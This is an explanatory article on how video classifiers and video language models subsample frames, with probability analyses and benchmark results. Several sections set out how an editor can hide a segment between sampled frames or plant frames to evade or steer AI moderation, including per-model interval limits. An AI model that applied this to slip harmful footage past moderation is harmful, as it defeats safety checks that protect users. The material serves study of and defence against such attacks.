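# Frame subsampling in video understanding and how it makes video classifiers exploitable

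## How video systems choose which frames to read

Frame subsampling is the practice of reading only some of the still images, or frames, in a video. Nearly every program that interprets video does it, because reading every frame would take too much computation and most of the frames would be repetitive. These programs include video classifiers, which assign labels such as "surfing" or "violence" to a clip, and video language models, which receive encoded frames together with text and answer in text. The program's output depends on which frames it reads, while a human viewer sees all of them, so someone can edit a video to make the program interpret it differently from a person. This weakness has practical consequences because companies use such programs to moderate uploads, summarise recordings and search footage.

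### Frames, tokens and cost

A video is a sequence of still images called frames, and its frame rate is the number of frames shown per second (fps). Common rates are 24, 25 and 30 fps. At 30 fps, neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and in ordinary footage very little moves in that time. Someone who takes five seconds to cross a room appears in 150 frames, but five or ten are enough to recognise the action. Subsampling relies on this redundancy, which holds within a shot but not across a cut, where one frame may have nothing in common with the next. An editor can also make a shot very short.

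A language model takes its input as tokens, which it represents as lists of numbers. A short English word is usually one token, while a video frame typically takes between a few dozen and a few hundred. Google's Gemini models before Gemini 3 use 258 tokens per frame. At that rate, all 18,000 frames of a ten-minute video at 30 frames per second take about 4.6 million tokens. Reading one frame per second reduces this to 600 frames and about 155,000 tokens.

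Models have since come to use fewer tokens per frame. According to Google Cloud's documentation page *Video understanding*, Gemini 3 models use 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution, so ten minutes of video at 1 fps now takes about 42,000 tokens. (Google's separate developer guide to the Gemini API still lists 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution, but it also treats low resolution as the default, so the two pages roughly agree on how many tokens a default request uses.) Gemini 3.1 Pro still can't read all 18,000 frames at once, because at 70 tokens each they come to 1.26 million tokens. Its input limit is 1,048,576, as listed in *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark of specialised actions.

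Computation also grows faster than the number of tokens. In a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, the attention mechanism compares every token with all the earlier ones, so thirty times the tokens means roughly nine hundred times the comparisons. Some recent models reduce this growth. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models in *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), uses a linear form of attention, which needs less computation, in 24 of its 32 layers and full attention in the other eight.

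### From file to answer

The system first decodes the video. A compressed video file stores some complete frames and describes the rest as changes to other frames, so a decoder has to rebuild them as ordinary images. A sampler, the rule or model that decides which frames the system reads, picks some of these images and drops the others. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each chosen frame into a grid of visual tokens. The system combines the results from the chosen frames, and an output stage produces either label scores or text.

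Video language models need one more part, a small network (the projector, or merger) that converts the encoder's tokens into the form the language model expects. From there on, pictures and words share a single allowance. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, write the constraint as an inequality. If the system reads N frames, keeps P tokens from each, and the user's prompt takes L tokens, then

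N · P + L ≤ B,

where B is the most the language model can take in. A designer can spend the allowance on many coarse frames or on a few detailed ones. Either choice leaves something out.

*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pipeline with the sampler as an explicit step. Given a video V and the user's question q, the sampler π returns a set of frame positions, S = π(V, q). The model computes its answer from the question and only the frames at those positions: y = f(V_S, q). If the sampler picks the same positions in two videos and the frames there are identical, the model receives the same visual input for both, however different the videos look to a viewer. A frame outside S can affect the answer only by changing which positions the sampler picks.

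Gemini also receives the audio track, at 32 tokens per second, so an event that falls between two sampled frames may still be audible. Many open models accept only images.

### The samplers

Uniform sampling reads frames at equal intervals, whatever they show. In its simplest form, the frame budget (the number of frames the system reads from one video) is constant. Cao and colleagues give 8, 16 and 32 as usual values. Zhu and colleagues note that implementations typically include the first and last frames, so N frames over D seconds are D/(N − 1) seconds apart. Sixteen frames are then eight seconds apart in a two-minute clip and four minutes apart in an hour-long video. The method takes little compute and is entirely predictable, and the unread stretches grow in proportion to the video's length.

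The other common form of uniform sampling starts from a target frame rate. According to *Multimodal Data Processing*, the documentation for VeOmni, a software library for training such models, the library multiplies the video's duration by the target rate to get a frame count. It then adjusts this count to fit between a minimum and a maximum, rounds it down to a multiple the encoder can handle, and spaces that many frames evenly over the whole video.

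The minimum and maximum number of frames can matter more than the sampling rate. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes how Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, samples a five-second clip. The model reads ten frames at 2 fps and four at 1 fps. At 0.5 fps the calculation gives two and a half frames, but the minimum is four, so the model reads the same four frames as at 1 fps. Long videos reach the maximum instead. *NEST* (2026), a benchmark built on whole films, requests 1 fps but caps the total at 768 frames. For an average film in the collection, this works out to 0.13 fps, or one frame every seven or eight seconds. Once a video is long enough to reach the cap, a fixed-rate sampler takes the same number of frames however long the video is, and the nominal rate overstates how much the model reads.

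Action classifiers of the 2010s often chose frames partly at random. In *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016), Limin Wang and colleagues divided each training video into a few equal parts and drew one short snippet at random from each. This spread the snippets over the whole video and gave the network slightly different material each time. At test time they sampled at equal intervals instead. The random draw was meant to improve training, not security, but it also prevents anyone from knowing in advance which frame of a part the system will read.

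Unlike these rules, samplers that remove near-duplicates take into account what the frames show. They take a fairly dense uniform sample and run each frame through an encoder such as CLIP, a network that maps pictures and captions into one space of vectors. When the vectors of two frames point in nearly the same direction, the sampler drops one of the frames. This reduces a long static lecture to a few slides but keeps most of the shots in a montage. Zhu and colleagues point out that the selection ignores the user's question, so many of the remaining frames may be irrelevant to it.

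Query-guided sampling selects frames by their relevance to the question. The sampler scores each candidate frame, usually with a smaller vision-language model, and passes mainly the highest-scoring frames to the large model. Differential Keyframe Selection also accounts for redundancy among frames. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) adds a term that rewards spread over the video, so that one relevant scene doesn't take up all the available frames. FRAG ranks frames by relevance but scores them with a full-size video language model, which takes a lot of compute. In Cao and colleagues' overview, FRAG reduces 256 candidates to 32 frames. The candidates come from a preliminary sample, so a moment that falls between two of them never receives a score, however relevant it is. An editor can also try to manipulate the scores.

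A content-based sampler can choose how much detail to keep in each frame as well as which frames to read. *LDDR* (2026) proposes a sampler that gives each selected frame between 256 and 1,024 tokens. The total number of tokens is fixed, so lowering the resolution of some frames makes room for more frames.

In the newest family, the model itself requests frames, usually after a rough first pass. *video-SALMONN-R³* (2026) presents a two-pass model. The first pass samples at 10 frames per second, up to 768 frames, with each frame limited to 44,100 pixels (a square of 210 by 210). For a ten-minute video, the 768-frame limit lowers the rate to about 1.3 frames per second. The model then picks a segment, and the second pass rereads only that segment, with at most 128 frames but four times the pixels in each. If the first pass misses an event, the second pass covers it only if it happens to fall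 in the chosen segment.

### Combining frames, and compressing them

A classifier that scores each frame separately has to combine the scores into one, traditionally by taking the mean. Suppose a system reads sixteen frames, and one scores 0.96 for "violence" while the other fifteen score zero. The mean is 0.06, so the clip passes under any ordinary threshold. Taking the maximum, 0.96, would flag the clip, but this method also raises more false alarms. If each harmless frame has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and errors are independent, a harmless ten-minute video read at 1 fps has a 99.8% chance of triggering at least one. Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but a single misscored frame is still enough to flag a harmless video.

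Learned attention lies between taking the mean and taking the maximum. The network computes a weight for each frame, with the weights adding up to one, and combines the frames as a weighted sum. This sum equals the mean when the weights are equal and approaches a maximum when nearly all the weight is on one frame. Which of the two it resembles on a given video depends on training rather than a manual setting. Video language models usually have no separate combining step. They place the tokens of all the frames in a single sequence with the question, and the language model's attention layers weight them.

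Before that point, most systems also reduce the number of tokens within each frame. They usually do this by average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring tokens with their mean, or by bilinear interpolation, which resamples the grid as when shrinking a photograph. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a 14 × 14 grid shrinks to 7 × 7, which reduces 196 tokens to 49. An object that fills 4% of the picture covers about eight tokens in the first grid and two in the second, and those two blend the object with its surroundings. Some designs keep far fewer tokens, such as LLaMA-VID, which keeps two per frame.

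Qwen3-VL uses a learned version of the same idea. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and a plain-text timestamp precedes each pair of consecutive sampled frames. At a resolution of 896 × 512, each pair in the five-second clip above starts as a grid of 56 × 32 patches and is reduced to 28 × 16, or 448 tokens. The clip's ten sampled frames make five pairs, for a total of 2,240 tokens.

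Systems can compress video further after encoding it, and live streams often need this because the video keeps arriving. *From Overhead to Memory* tests compression that keeps only 12.5% or 25% of the tokens and runs at each step, before the model receives the question. At 12.5%, the native timestamps fill 41% to 66% of the remaining positions, depending on the dataset, which leaves little space for the pictures.

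Zhu and colleagues name two ways that important frames can fail to affect a system's output. In omission, the sampler never picks them. In suppression, the system reads them, but compression has blurred them or later stages give them too little weight. Improving the sampler helps only with omission.

### What current systems do

Google's Gemini samples video at one frame per second (1 fps) by default. The service places all the frames in the model's input in a single pass, with a timestamp for every second. The developer guide calls this static processing. Developers can set another rate or restrict the analysis to part of the video. According to the guide, 1 fps may lose detail in fast action or quick scene changes. Google Cloud says the rate may change in future.

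In September 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced an alternative mode in which the model chooses what to watch, at what speed, and whether to use frames, sound or a transcript. According to the developer guide, the model receives the question and issues a call for a segment of the video or for its audio transcript, which a tool loads and returns. The model reasons about this material and issues another call if it needs one, perhaps for the same seconds at a higher frame rate or resolution, before it answers. In Google's example, the model first looks through a lecture's transcript for the main topics, then loads frames to check the slides.

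Gemini's agentic mode cut the average query on one long-video test from 397,600 tokens to 47,700, while accuracy went from 87.5% to 88.5%, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* (2026). It saves tokens by leaving parts of the video unloaded, so the model may never request the frames showing an event if the transcript has no trace of it and that part of the video seems irrelevant to the question. Google's guide recommends static processing for tasks that need frame-level precision across an entire clip. The agentic mode is off by default and works only on certain Flash and Flash-Lite models, so a developer who changes nothing still gets one frame per second.

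The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* evaluates Qwen3-VL at 2 fps, with limits of 2,048 frames and about 224,000 video tokens. Others who use the model set different limits, such as 768 frames in *NEST*. Qwen3-VL is no longer the newest in its line. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* now recommends the hosted models qwen4-max, qwen3.7-plus and qwen3.8-flash. It lists a maximum video length of two hours for them but no sampling rate.

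Evaluators of OpenAI's models choose the frames themselves and send them as images. For GPT-5, *MEDit-Bench* (2026) samples videos at 1 fps and, if a video is longer than 80 seconds, combines every four frames into one image as a 2 × 2 grid. *VideoNet* limits GPT-5 to 56 frames and the later GPT-5.4 to 256. An outsider who knows that a moderation tool runs on GPT-5.4 therefore still doesn't know how the tool samples frames.

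The table applies some of these settings to videos of two lengths. Each interval is the video's duration divided by the frame count, assuming the system spaces its frames evenly once it reaches its maximum number of frames.

| Model | Sampling rule | Setting taken from | Ten-minute video | Two-hour film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, static mode | 1 fps | Google | 600 frames, every 1 s | 7,200 frames, every 1 s |
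| Qwen3-VL | 2 fps, at most 2,048 frames | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | 1,200 frames, every 0.5 s | 2,048 frames, every 3.5 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 fps, at most 256 frames | *VideoNet* | 256 frames, every 2.3 s | 256 frames, every 28 s |
| Molmo2 | 4 fps, at most 64 frames | *VideoNet* | 64 frames, every 9.4 s | 64 frames, every 113 s |
| InternVL3.5 | 32 frames | *NEST* | 32 frames, every 19 s | 32 frames, every 225 s |

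Molmo2 has the highest nominal rate in the table and, on a ten-minute video, the second-longest interval.

Cao and colleagues write that Gemini 1.5 Pro samples 16 frames uniformly from each video, which contradicts Google's documentation. They cite Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023), but that report predates Gemini 1.5 Pro. It describes benchmark tests of the first generation of Gemini models, in which the evaluators took 16 equally spaced frames from each clip. It does not describe the service that customers use.

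Independent evidence on the service points to 1 fps. *ActionAtlas* (2024), a benchmark of sports actions that includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, reports that the token count in Google's web console depended only on a video's duration in seconds. The researchers then put unrelated still images at selected positions in ordinary videos and asked the model for a full description. When the positions were right, the model described only the still images, which confirmed the rate of one frame per second and showed which frame of each second the service read at the time. The 16-frame figure is therefore wrong for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the mistake is understandable because benchmark settings often differ from service defaults. For most of its Gemini 2.5 benchmarks, for example, Google sampled at 1 fps and then thinned the result to at most 256 frames, according to its *Advancing the frontier of video understanding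 with Gemini 2.5*.

### What an editor controls and knows

The person who edits a video controls every frame, the order of the frames, the soundtrack and the total length. Under a fixed-number rule, making the video longer widens the gaps between the frames that the system reads. The editor normally doesn't control what happens after upload. An operator may re-encode the file at another frame rate, cut it into pieces, or ask a question the editor did not foresee.

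How much outsiders know about the sampler depends on the system. If a model is open and uses default settings, anyone can read the sampling rule in the code. The maker of a hosted service may publish the rule, as Google does. If it doesn't, outsiders can sometimes work out the rule from the model's answers, as the *ActionAtlas* test shows. That requires access to the answers, and a moderation system may return only an acceptance or a refusal, or nothing at all.

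How much an editor needs to know about the sampling depends on the aim. An editor who wants to plant a single frame that the system will read and a viewer will barely notice has to know fairly exactly where the system reads. Hiding an inserted segment, a short run of foreign footage that any viewer would see, requires far less knowledge. Cao and colleagues assume an editor who doesn't know the model, its weights or its sampling rate, can't query it, and inserts the segment at a random point. The editor knows only that such models read few frames, and relies on the odds that the segment falls between them. With samplers that choose by content, altering the frames can also change which ones the system reads, because the selection S = π(V, q) depends on the video.

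## What a limited set of frames can and cannot detect

An edit to the picture can affect the output only by changing frames that the system reads, so anyone can calculate the odds that a segment will fall entirely between sampled frames. For example, suppose a system reads one frame per second, at fixed positions, from a silent 25 fps video. If the frames are numbered from 0, the system reads frames 0, 25, 50, 75 and so on, and ignores the 24 frames between each pair.

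### Altering, inserting and replacing frames

If an editor repaints only frame 10, which the system doesn't read, the system's input stays the same. Its answer will stay the same too, provided the system is deterministic. The editor could even repaint all 24 unread frames in every second, 96% of the total, without changing the answer.

Re-encoding the file can slightly change a frame that the system reads, even if the editor never touched that frame. A compressed file may store the frame as a prediction from the repainted one plus a correction, and the encoder rounds such corrections, as Zanella, Naeem and colleagues explain in *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* (2026).

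In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) placed two short action clips in a longer background video and made a twin with the clips in the opposite order. They then gave the model a claim about which action came first. When the sampled frames missed both clips, the twins gave the model identical input, and each of nine open models accepted true and false claims equally often. With 16 frames, LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted 95% of the claims and InternVL3-8B accepted 59%. The rates for true and false claims had to be equal because the inputs were identical, so their equality doesn't measure the models' skill. Adding timestamps didn't help because the timestamps were for background frames.

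Inserting a frame has a different effect because it moves every later frame back one place. If the editor inserts a picture as the new frame 10, the old frame 24 moves to position 25 and the old frame 49 to position 50. The system never reads the new picture, but after that point it reads footage from 0.04 seconds earlier than it would have. Removing a frame makes it read footage from 0.04 seconds later. The shift hardly matters in a steady shot, but next to a cut it can make the system read a frame from a different scene.

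Each inserted picture shifts all later frames by one position. If a system reads every 25th frame and an editor inserts one picture before each of the original frames 25, 50, 75 and so on, the pictures land at positions 25, 51, 77 and so on. The system reads the first picture and none of the next 24. If the system instead spreads a fixed number of frames over the whole video, changing the video's length shifts the sampled positions throughout. Sixteen frames over 120 seconds are 7.5 seconds apart. Adding four seconds at the end increases the spacing to 7.75 seconds, so the system samples different moments even in the part before the addition.

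Replacing the frames at positions 0, 25, 50 and so on keeps the remaining frames in position and gives the editor control of everything the model receives, so four per cent of the frames determine the output. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, point out that the replacements could come from the matching positions of a second video, and the system would then return the same labels for both. They call their method image insertion, but in the sampling tests they describe, the images replaced existing frames. When they remove frames, they fill each gap with a copy of a neighbouring frame, so later frames also stay in position.

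All this assumes that the sampled positions don't depend on what the frames show. If the sampler selects frames by content, editing a frame that would otherwise go unread can change the output. For example, suppose a query-guided sampler keeps the 32 highest-ranked of 256 candidate frames. If an edit moves the 33rd frame up to 32nd, the system reads that frame and drops another that the editor never touched.

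CodecSelect, the sampler that Zanella and colleagues propose, responds to changes in any frame. It adds up a measure of visual change over all the frames since the last one it kept, and keeps another when this total plus the elapsed time reaches a threshold. It scales one part of the measure by the lowest and highest values in the whole video, so a single frame with an extreme value can alter the scores of all the others.

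### The chance of reading a segment

Suppose a video lasts T seconds, a system reads n frames from it at intervals of Δ = T/n, and an inserted segment lasts s seconds, where s is less than Δ. The frames have this spacing if the system divides the video into n equal parts and reads the centre frame of each. *TempCloze* (2026), a benchmark on identifying the missing middle of a video, samples frames this way.

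For 16 frames from a 120-second video, this spacing is 7.5 seconds, or 8 seconds if the grid includes the first and last frames. Cao and colleagues' earlier paper, *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, uses the 8-second figure for the same example and points out that a 4-second clip can fit entirely between two sampled frames.

If the grid is fixed and the editor knows it, the editor can place the 4-second segment, or any segment shorter than the interval, between two sampled frames, and the system will miss it every time. The intervals in the table of current systems above are therefore also limits on how long a hidden segment can be. For InternVL3.5 at 32 frames, the limit in a two-hour film is 225 seconds.

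Now let the system draw a random starting point between 0 and Δ, and read at equal intervals from there. As the starting point moves through one full interval, a read lies inside the segment for exactly s of the Δ seconds. The chance of reading the segment is therefore

s/Δ = ns/T,

wherever the segment lies. In the example this is 4/7.5, or 53.3%, which leaves a 46.7% chance of a miss. *Caved or Convinced* uses the same quantity under the name "coverage ratio". A uniform grid can miss an event exactly when the ratio is below 1.

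The odds are nearly the same when the grid is fixed and the segment's position is random, as when an editor places the segment without knowing anything about the sampler. The ends of the video make a small difference. On the 8-second grid, the system misses a randomly placed 4-second segment 51.7% of the time, partly because two of the frames it reads are the very first and last.

The same calculation applies to short events in ordinary footage. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) gives the example of a 130-second cooking video in which one pour lasts from 38.0 to 39.0 seconds. Sampling sixteen frames, one every 8.125 seconds from a random starting point, would catch a one-second event 12.3% of the time. If the frames are taken from the middle of sixteen equal segments, the nearest ones fall at 36.6 and 44.7 seconds and miss the pour. Sixteen evenly spaced frames that include the first and last frames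 of the video also miss it.

Drawing all the times independently at random is worse than shifting a grid, because some sampled frames fall close together and leave long stretches unsampled elsewhere. Each frame misses the segment with probability 1 − s/T, so all n miss it with probability (1 − s/T)ⁿ. In the 120-second example, that probability is (29/30)¹⁶, or 58.1%.

A compromise is to draw one random time in each 7.5-second interval, as Temporal Segment Networks do in training with short snippets. If the segment lies within one interval, the chance of a miss is again 46.7%. If it straddles a boundary, with x seconds on one side and s − x on the other, both draws have to miss it, which happens with probability

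(1 − x/Δ)(1 − (s − x)/Δ).

The chance of missing the segment is largest when the boundary cuts it in half. With two seconds on each side, that chance is (11/15)², or 53.8%. The table gives the chance of a miss when the editor knows the sampling method but can't predict the random draw, and places the segment where a miss is most likely.

| How the system chooses 16 times in 120 seconds | Chance of missing a 4-second segment |
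|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 100% |
| Independent random times | 58.1% |
| One random time in each 7.5-second interval | 53.8% |
| Equal intervals from a random starting point | 46.7% |

Some current methods draw frames independently. *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) draws several sets of frames uniformly at random, partly because fixed samplers miss key frames. Two sets of 16 frames drawn this way would miss the 4-second segment about 34% of the time. If the 32 frames were equally spaced, they would be 3.75 seconds apart, so at least one would fall within the segment.

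### Why 16 frames cannot do better

In this example, no other way of choosing the 16 times to read guarantees a higher chance of catching the 4-second segment than the random starting point does. Suppose the 120 seconds are divided into 30 separate four-second slots. Sixteen reads can fall in at most 16 of them, so the average chance that the system reads a given slot is at most 16/30, or 53.3%. At least one slot must therefore have a chance of 53.3% or less, and an editor who knows the method can put the segment there. The random starting point gives every 4-second segment a chance of exactly 53.3%.

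To be certain of catching any 4-second segment of a two-minute video, a system must read at least 30 frames, because the video contains 30 separate 4-second slots and with 29 frames at least one goes unread. Thirty are enough if the system reads the centre of each slot, but a grid that includes both end frames needs 31. Randomizing which frames are read saves little when the required chance is high, since a 90% chance of reading any given 4-second segment still takes 27 frames. The number of frames needed also grows with the video's length, reaching 900 for certainty over an hour. Sampling one frame per second, Gemini's default, catches any segment that lasts at least a second, however long the video.

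A similar result holds for guards on patrol. *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* (Garrec, 2016) studies a patroller who moves at limited speed through a network of paths while an attacker picks a place and a time. An attacker who picks the place at random limits the patroller's maximum chance of detection. If the patroller can tour the whole network without repeating any stretch, starting the tour at a random point achieves that maximum. It equals the duration of the attack divided by the time a full tour takes, or 1 if the attack lasts longer than the tour. For video, the corresponding ratio is the segment's length divided by the sampling interval.

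### Samplers that react to what they have read

A sampler that chooses each frame based on earlier ones can't beat the limit if the frames outside the segment look the same wherever the segment lies. When an editor replaces one slot of a clean video with foreign footage, everything the sampler receives before reading that slot matches the clean video, so it makes the same choices. It finds the segment only if the replaced slot is among the 16 or fewer it would visit on the clean video. Averaged over the 30 slots, the chance is again at most 53.3%.

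This is the ordinary mathematics of searching an unsorted list. An appendix to *Better-than-classical Grover search via quantum error detection and suppression* (2022), a paper on quantum computing, shows that each query adds 1/N to the chance of finding one marked item among N, even when the searcher avoids items already ruled out. (Its formula gives 17/30 for 16 queries because it allows a final guess, whereas a video system has to read the segment to report what it shows.)

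Sampled frames can still reveal an event that none of them shows if the event leaves traces, as many real events do. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lamp that is off in one sampled frame and lit in the next, which shows that someone switched it on although no frame shows the action. The benchmark includes sets of four frames, usually two near each end of a recording and none in between, with labels for what each set establishes.

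These sets of four frames failed to establish the action in 87% of cases for actions such as lifting or touching an object, which rarely leave a lasting change. For the other types, such as moving an object or opening something, they failed in 14% to 25% of cases.

If a lamp goes on and a notebook opens between the same two sampled frames, the frames show that both actions happened but not in which order. The same problem affects 610 of the benchmark's 2,316 inputs. Foreign footage that replaces part of a video may leave no trace at all, because the original video resumes unchanged afterward.

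Choosing frames by content can capture fewer events than spacing them uniformly. On the benchmark *Moment-Video* (2026), 64 uniformly spaced frames covered 582 of 609 brief events. A version of Adaptive Keyframe Sampling covered 567 with the same number of frames, and a method that repeatedly revisits the video covered 559 to 562.

A more promising way around the limit is to take a quick look at every frame before choosing which ones to process in full. The proof counts every frame that contributes any information, so it does not cover a rough pass over the whole video. CodecSelect makes such a pass using two signals that the decoder already computes. Residual energy measures how much of a frame the codec's prediction missed, and the intra-block ratio is the share of the frame that the file stores without reference to other frames. Both rise sharply at a hard cut. According to Zanella and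 colleagues, reading these signals adds 8% to decoding time and less than 1.5% to the total time per query. The added time is small because a system that samples at a fixed rate generally has to decode most of the file anyway.

As published, CodecSelect starts from a uniform grid and only drops frames, so it misses a segment between two grid positions even when the signals register the segment's cuts strongly. A sampler could instead add a read after each cut. With 16 reads, it could check every shot of a video with up to 16 shots, but an ordinary montage can have far more. The signals also respond weakly to gradual change, such as a slow pan, so CodecSelect also counts elapsed time.

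### The chance of reading a planted frame

An editor who plants a frame wants the system to read it, so the calculation runs the other way. Hosseini and colleagues consider a system that reads L frames at random, without repeats, from r frames, of which the editor has replaced K. The first frame drawn is an original with probability (r − K)/r. If it is, the next is an original with probability (r − K − 1)/(r − 1), and so on. The chance of drawing at least one planted frame is therefore

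1 − [(r − K)/r] × [(r − K − 1)/(r − 1)] × … × [(r − K − L + 1)/(r − L + 1)].

When K and L are both much smaller than r, the chance of drawing at least one planted frame is close to 1 − e^(−KL/r). When KL is also much smaller than r, the chance is close to KL/r. If one of the 25 frames in a second is planted and the classifier reads one at random, the chance is 4%. The expected number of planted frames drawn is KL/r. Hosseini and colleagues give this as an approximation, but it is exact for draws without repeats.

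Over a longer video, random reading will probably pick up some planted frames. With one planted frame and one random read in every second of a one-minute video, the system has a 91% chance of reading at least one planted frame. On average, 2.4 of the 60 frames it reads are planted, whereas an editor who knew a fixed sampling grid could supply all 60. The benefit of randomness depends on how the system combines its frames. If it takes the mean, the planted frames have about 4% of the weight, which fits Hosseini and colleagues' finding that randomly placed pictures did not dominate the labels returned by Google's service. If it takes the maximum, one planted frame can determine the output.

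### A published simulation

Cao and colleagues simulated uniform sampling in the appendix to *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. They took a video of 2,000 frames, inserted a segment of 1% to 10% of its length at a random position, and sampled 4, 8, 16 or 32 frames. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and counted how many sampled frames fell in the segment. They report that with 16 frames, any segment shorter than 6% of the video contains at most one sampled frame.

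The formula above explains the result. The number of reads in a segment is s/Δ, rounded either down or up. Sixteen frames are spaced 6.25% of the video apart, so a segment shorter than that gets one read or none. The formula also fits the result for 32 frames. A segment of 8% spans 2.56 intervals, so it gets three reads about 56% of the time, and the reported chance is slightly above 50%.

A segment short enough to contain at most one sampled frame may still contain one. With a random starting point and 16 frames, the system reads a frame from a segment that fills 6% of the video with probability 96%, and from one that fills 3% with probability 48%. Cao and colleagues use the 6% figure to justify 4-second clips in one-minute videos, but four seconds is 6.7% of a minute, which exceeds their bound. Sixteen frames in a minute are at most four seconds apart, so the system always reads at least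 one frame of such a clip. In a two-minute video, it reads one about half the time. If the videos are this short and the system reads 16 frames, missed frames alone can't explain the failure rates above 90% that Cao and colleagues measured in most of their tests on models.

The chance that n sampled frames all miss a segment of fixed duration s in a video of duration T is 1 − ns/T. This chance rises quickly as the video gets longer and then levels off, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. With 16 frames and a 4-second segment, it is 46.7% at two minutes, 73.3% at four, 89.3% at ten and 98.2% at an hour.

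A filter that works on the selected frames could detect a single harmful frame among 16, but it can't recover one that the sampler skipped. This difference matters for defences, although in practice Zhu and colleagues also count it as omission when the system selects very few harmful frames. A model may still fail to use a relevant frame that it receives. When *Moment-Video* supplied every source frame for 43 questions about brief events, Qwen3.6-27B answered nine correctly, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B five and Gemma-4-31B thirteen.

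## How much ordinary accuracy depends on the frames that are read

Several benchmarks show how much frame choice matters in unaltered videos. Researchers vary the number of frames, the sampler or the starting point of the sampling grid, and check the model's answers. Average accuracy usually rises with the number of frames, up to a point. Taking the same number of frames from slightly different moments barely changes average accuracy, but it changes many individual answers.

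### Necessary sampling density

*Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?* (Qu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's necessary sampling density as the lowest uniform sampling rate that gives enough information to answer it without prior knowledge of the video. The paper compares two questions about an hour of footage from a wearable camera. A system needs about one frame per minute, or 60 in all, to tell which places the wearer visited, because the wearer spends minutes at each place. It needs about one frame per second to tell in what order the wearer bagged groceries at a checkout. Uniform sampling at that rate takes 3,600 frames, although the bagging fills only a small part of the hour.

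Their benchmark, LSDBench, consists of questions about short sequences of actions like the bagging. The videos come from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings with human-written narrations. GPT-4o captioned each minute of video, and the researchers grouped the captions into scenes and then into activities. A language model wrote questions about stretches shorter than five minutes, and two rounds of filtering removed those that pointed to no clear segment or didn't fit the narrations. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote the answers. GPT-4o turned them into multiple-choice options, which the researchers revised to make the right one hard to guess from the text alone. Of 11,342 questions, 1,304 remained. They cover 400 videos that average 45 minutes, and the relevant segment averages three minutes.

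The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each model reads evenly spaced frames from the whole video.

| Frames | LongVA | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LongVila | InternVideo2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text only) | – | 30.5 | 30.2 | 36.9 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 36.6 | – |
| 8 | 31.7 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 46.9 |
| 32 | 30.9 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 31.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
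| 256 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| 768 | – | 45.4 | 52.5 | – | – |

Two frames from a 45-minute video raise Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 11 points, half the gain from 768 frames. Two frames can't show a sequence of actions within a three-minute segment, so the model presumably recognises the setting and rules out some of the options. Even here, then, part of the score doesn't depend on reading the relevant frames.

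Qu and colleagues also gave the models only the relevant segment. At one frame per second, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 64.8% of the questions correctly from the segment and 56.2% from the full video. The sampling density was the same, so the 8.6-point gap comes from having to find the relevant frames among roughly 2,500 irrelevant ones. They conclude that redundant frames add noise and lower accuracy.

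Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL don't support this. At one frame every ten seconds, it scored 49.6% on the segment alone and 50.2% on the full video; at one every five seconds, it scored 52.1% and 51.6%. At these rates the irrelevant frames added computation but hardly affected accuracy, while sampling the segment more densely helped. With 1,304 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the one-point dips between 128 and 256 frames in the table may be chance. Qwen2-VL's drop from 49.1% to 45.4% is harder to dismiss as chance.

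Qu and colleagues propose a method that reads the video twice. It first samples four frames per minute and keeps a quarter of them, chosen to look different from one another and be spread over time. The model then identifies the stretches that seem relevant to the question, and the system rereads those at one frame per second. With about 225 frames in total, Qwen2.5-VL scored 52.2%, nearly matching its 52.5% with 768 uniform frames, but it already scored 51.0% with 128 uniform frames.

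### Sixteen frames per second

Fast movement can require far more than one frame per second. In *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built F-16, a seven-billion-parameter model that merges the 16 frames of each second into about as many tokens as one frame would take. F-16 reads at most 1,760 frames, which covers 110 seconds at the full rate, so it reads only one frame every two seconds from an hour-long video.

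They compared F-16 with a version trained and tested at 1 fps. On Video-MME, a general benchmark with videos of up to an hour, accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 65.0%. After further training on sports footage, the differences were often much larger:

| Task | 1 fps | 16 fps |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics questions (accuracy) | 48.5 | 64.1 |
| Phases of a dive (accuracy) | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| Whether a basketball shot went in (F1 score) | 87.1 | 92.9 |
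| Number of football passes in ten seconds (accuracy) | 55.4 | 57.7 |

A few separate frames may not show which way a gymnast is turning or how far a diver has rotated. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller for basketball and football because the players' behaviour, the crowd's reaction or a change in the score can reveal an event that falls between the sampled frames.

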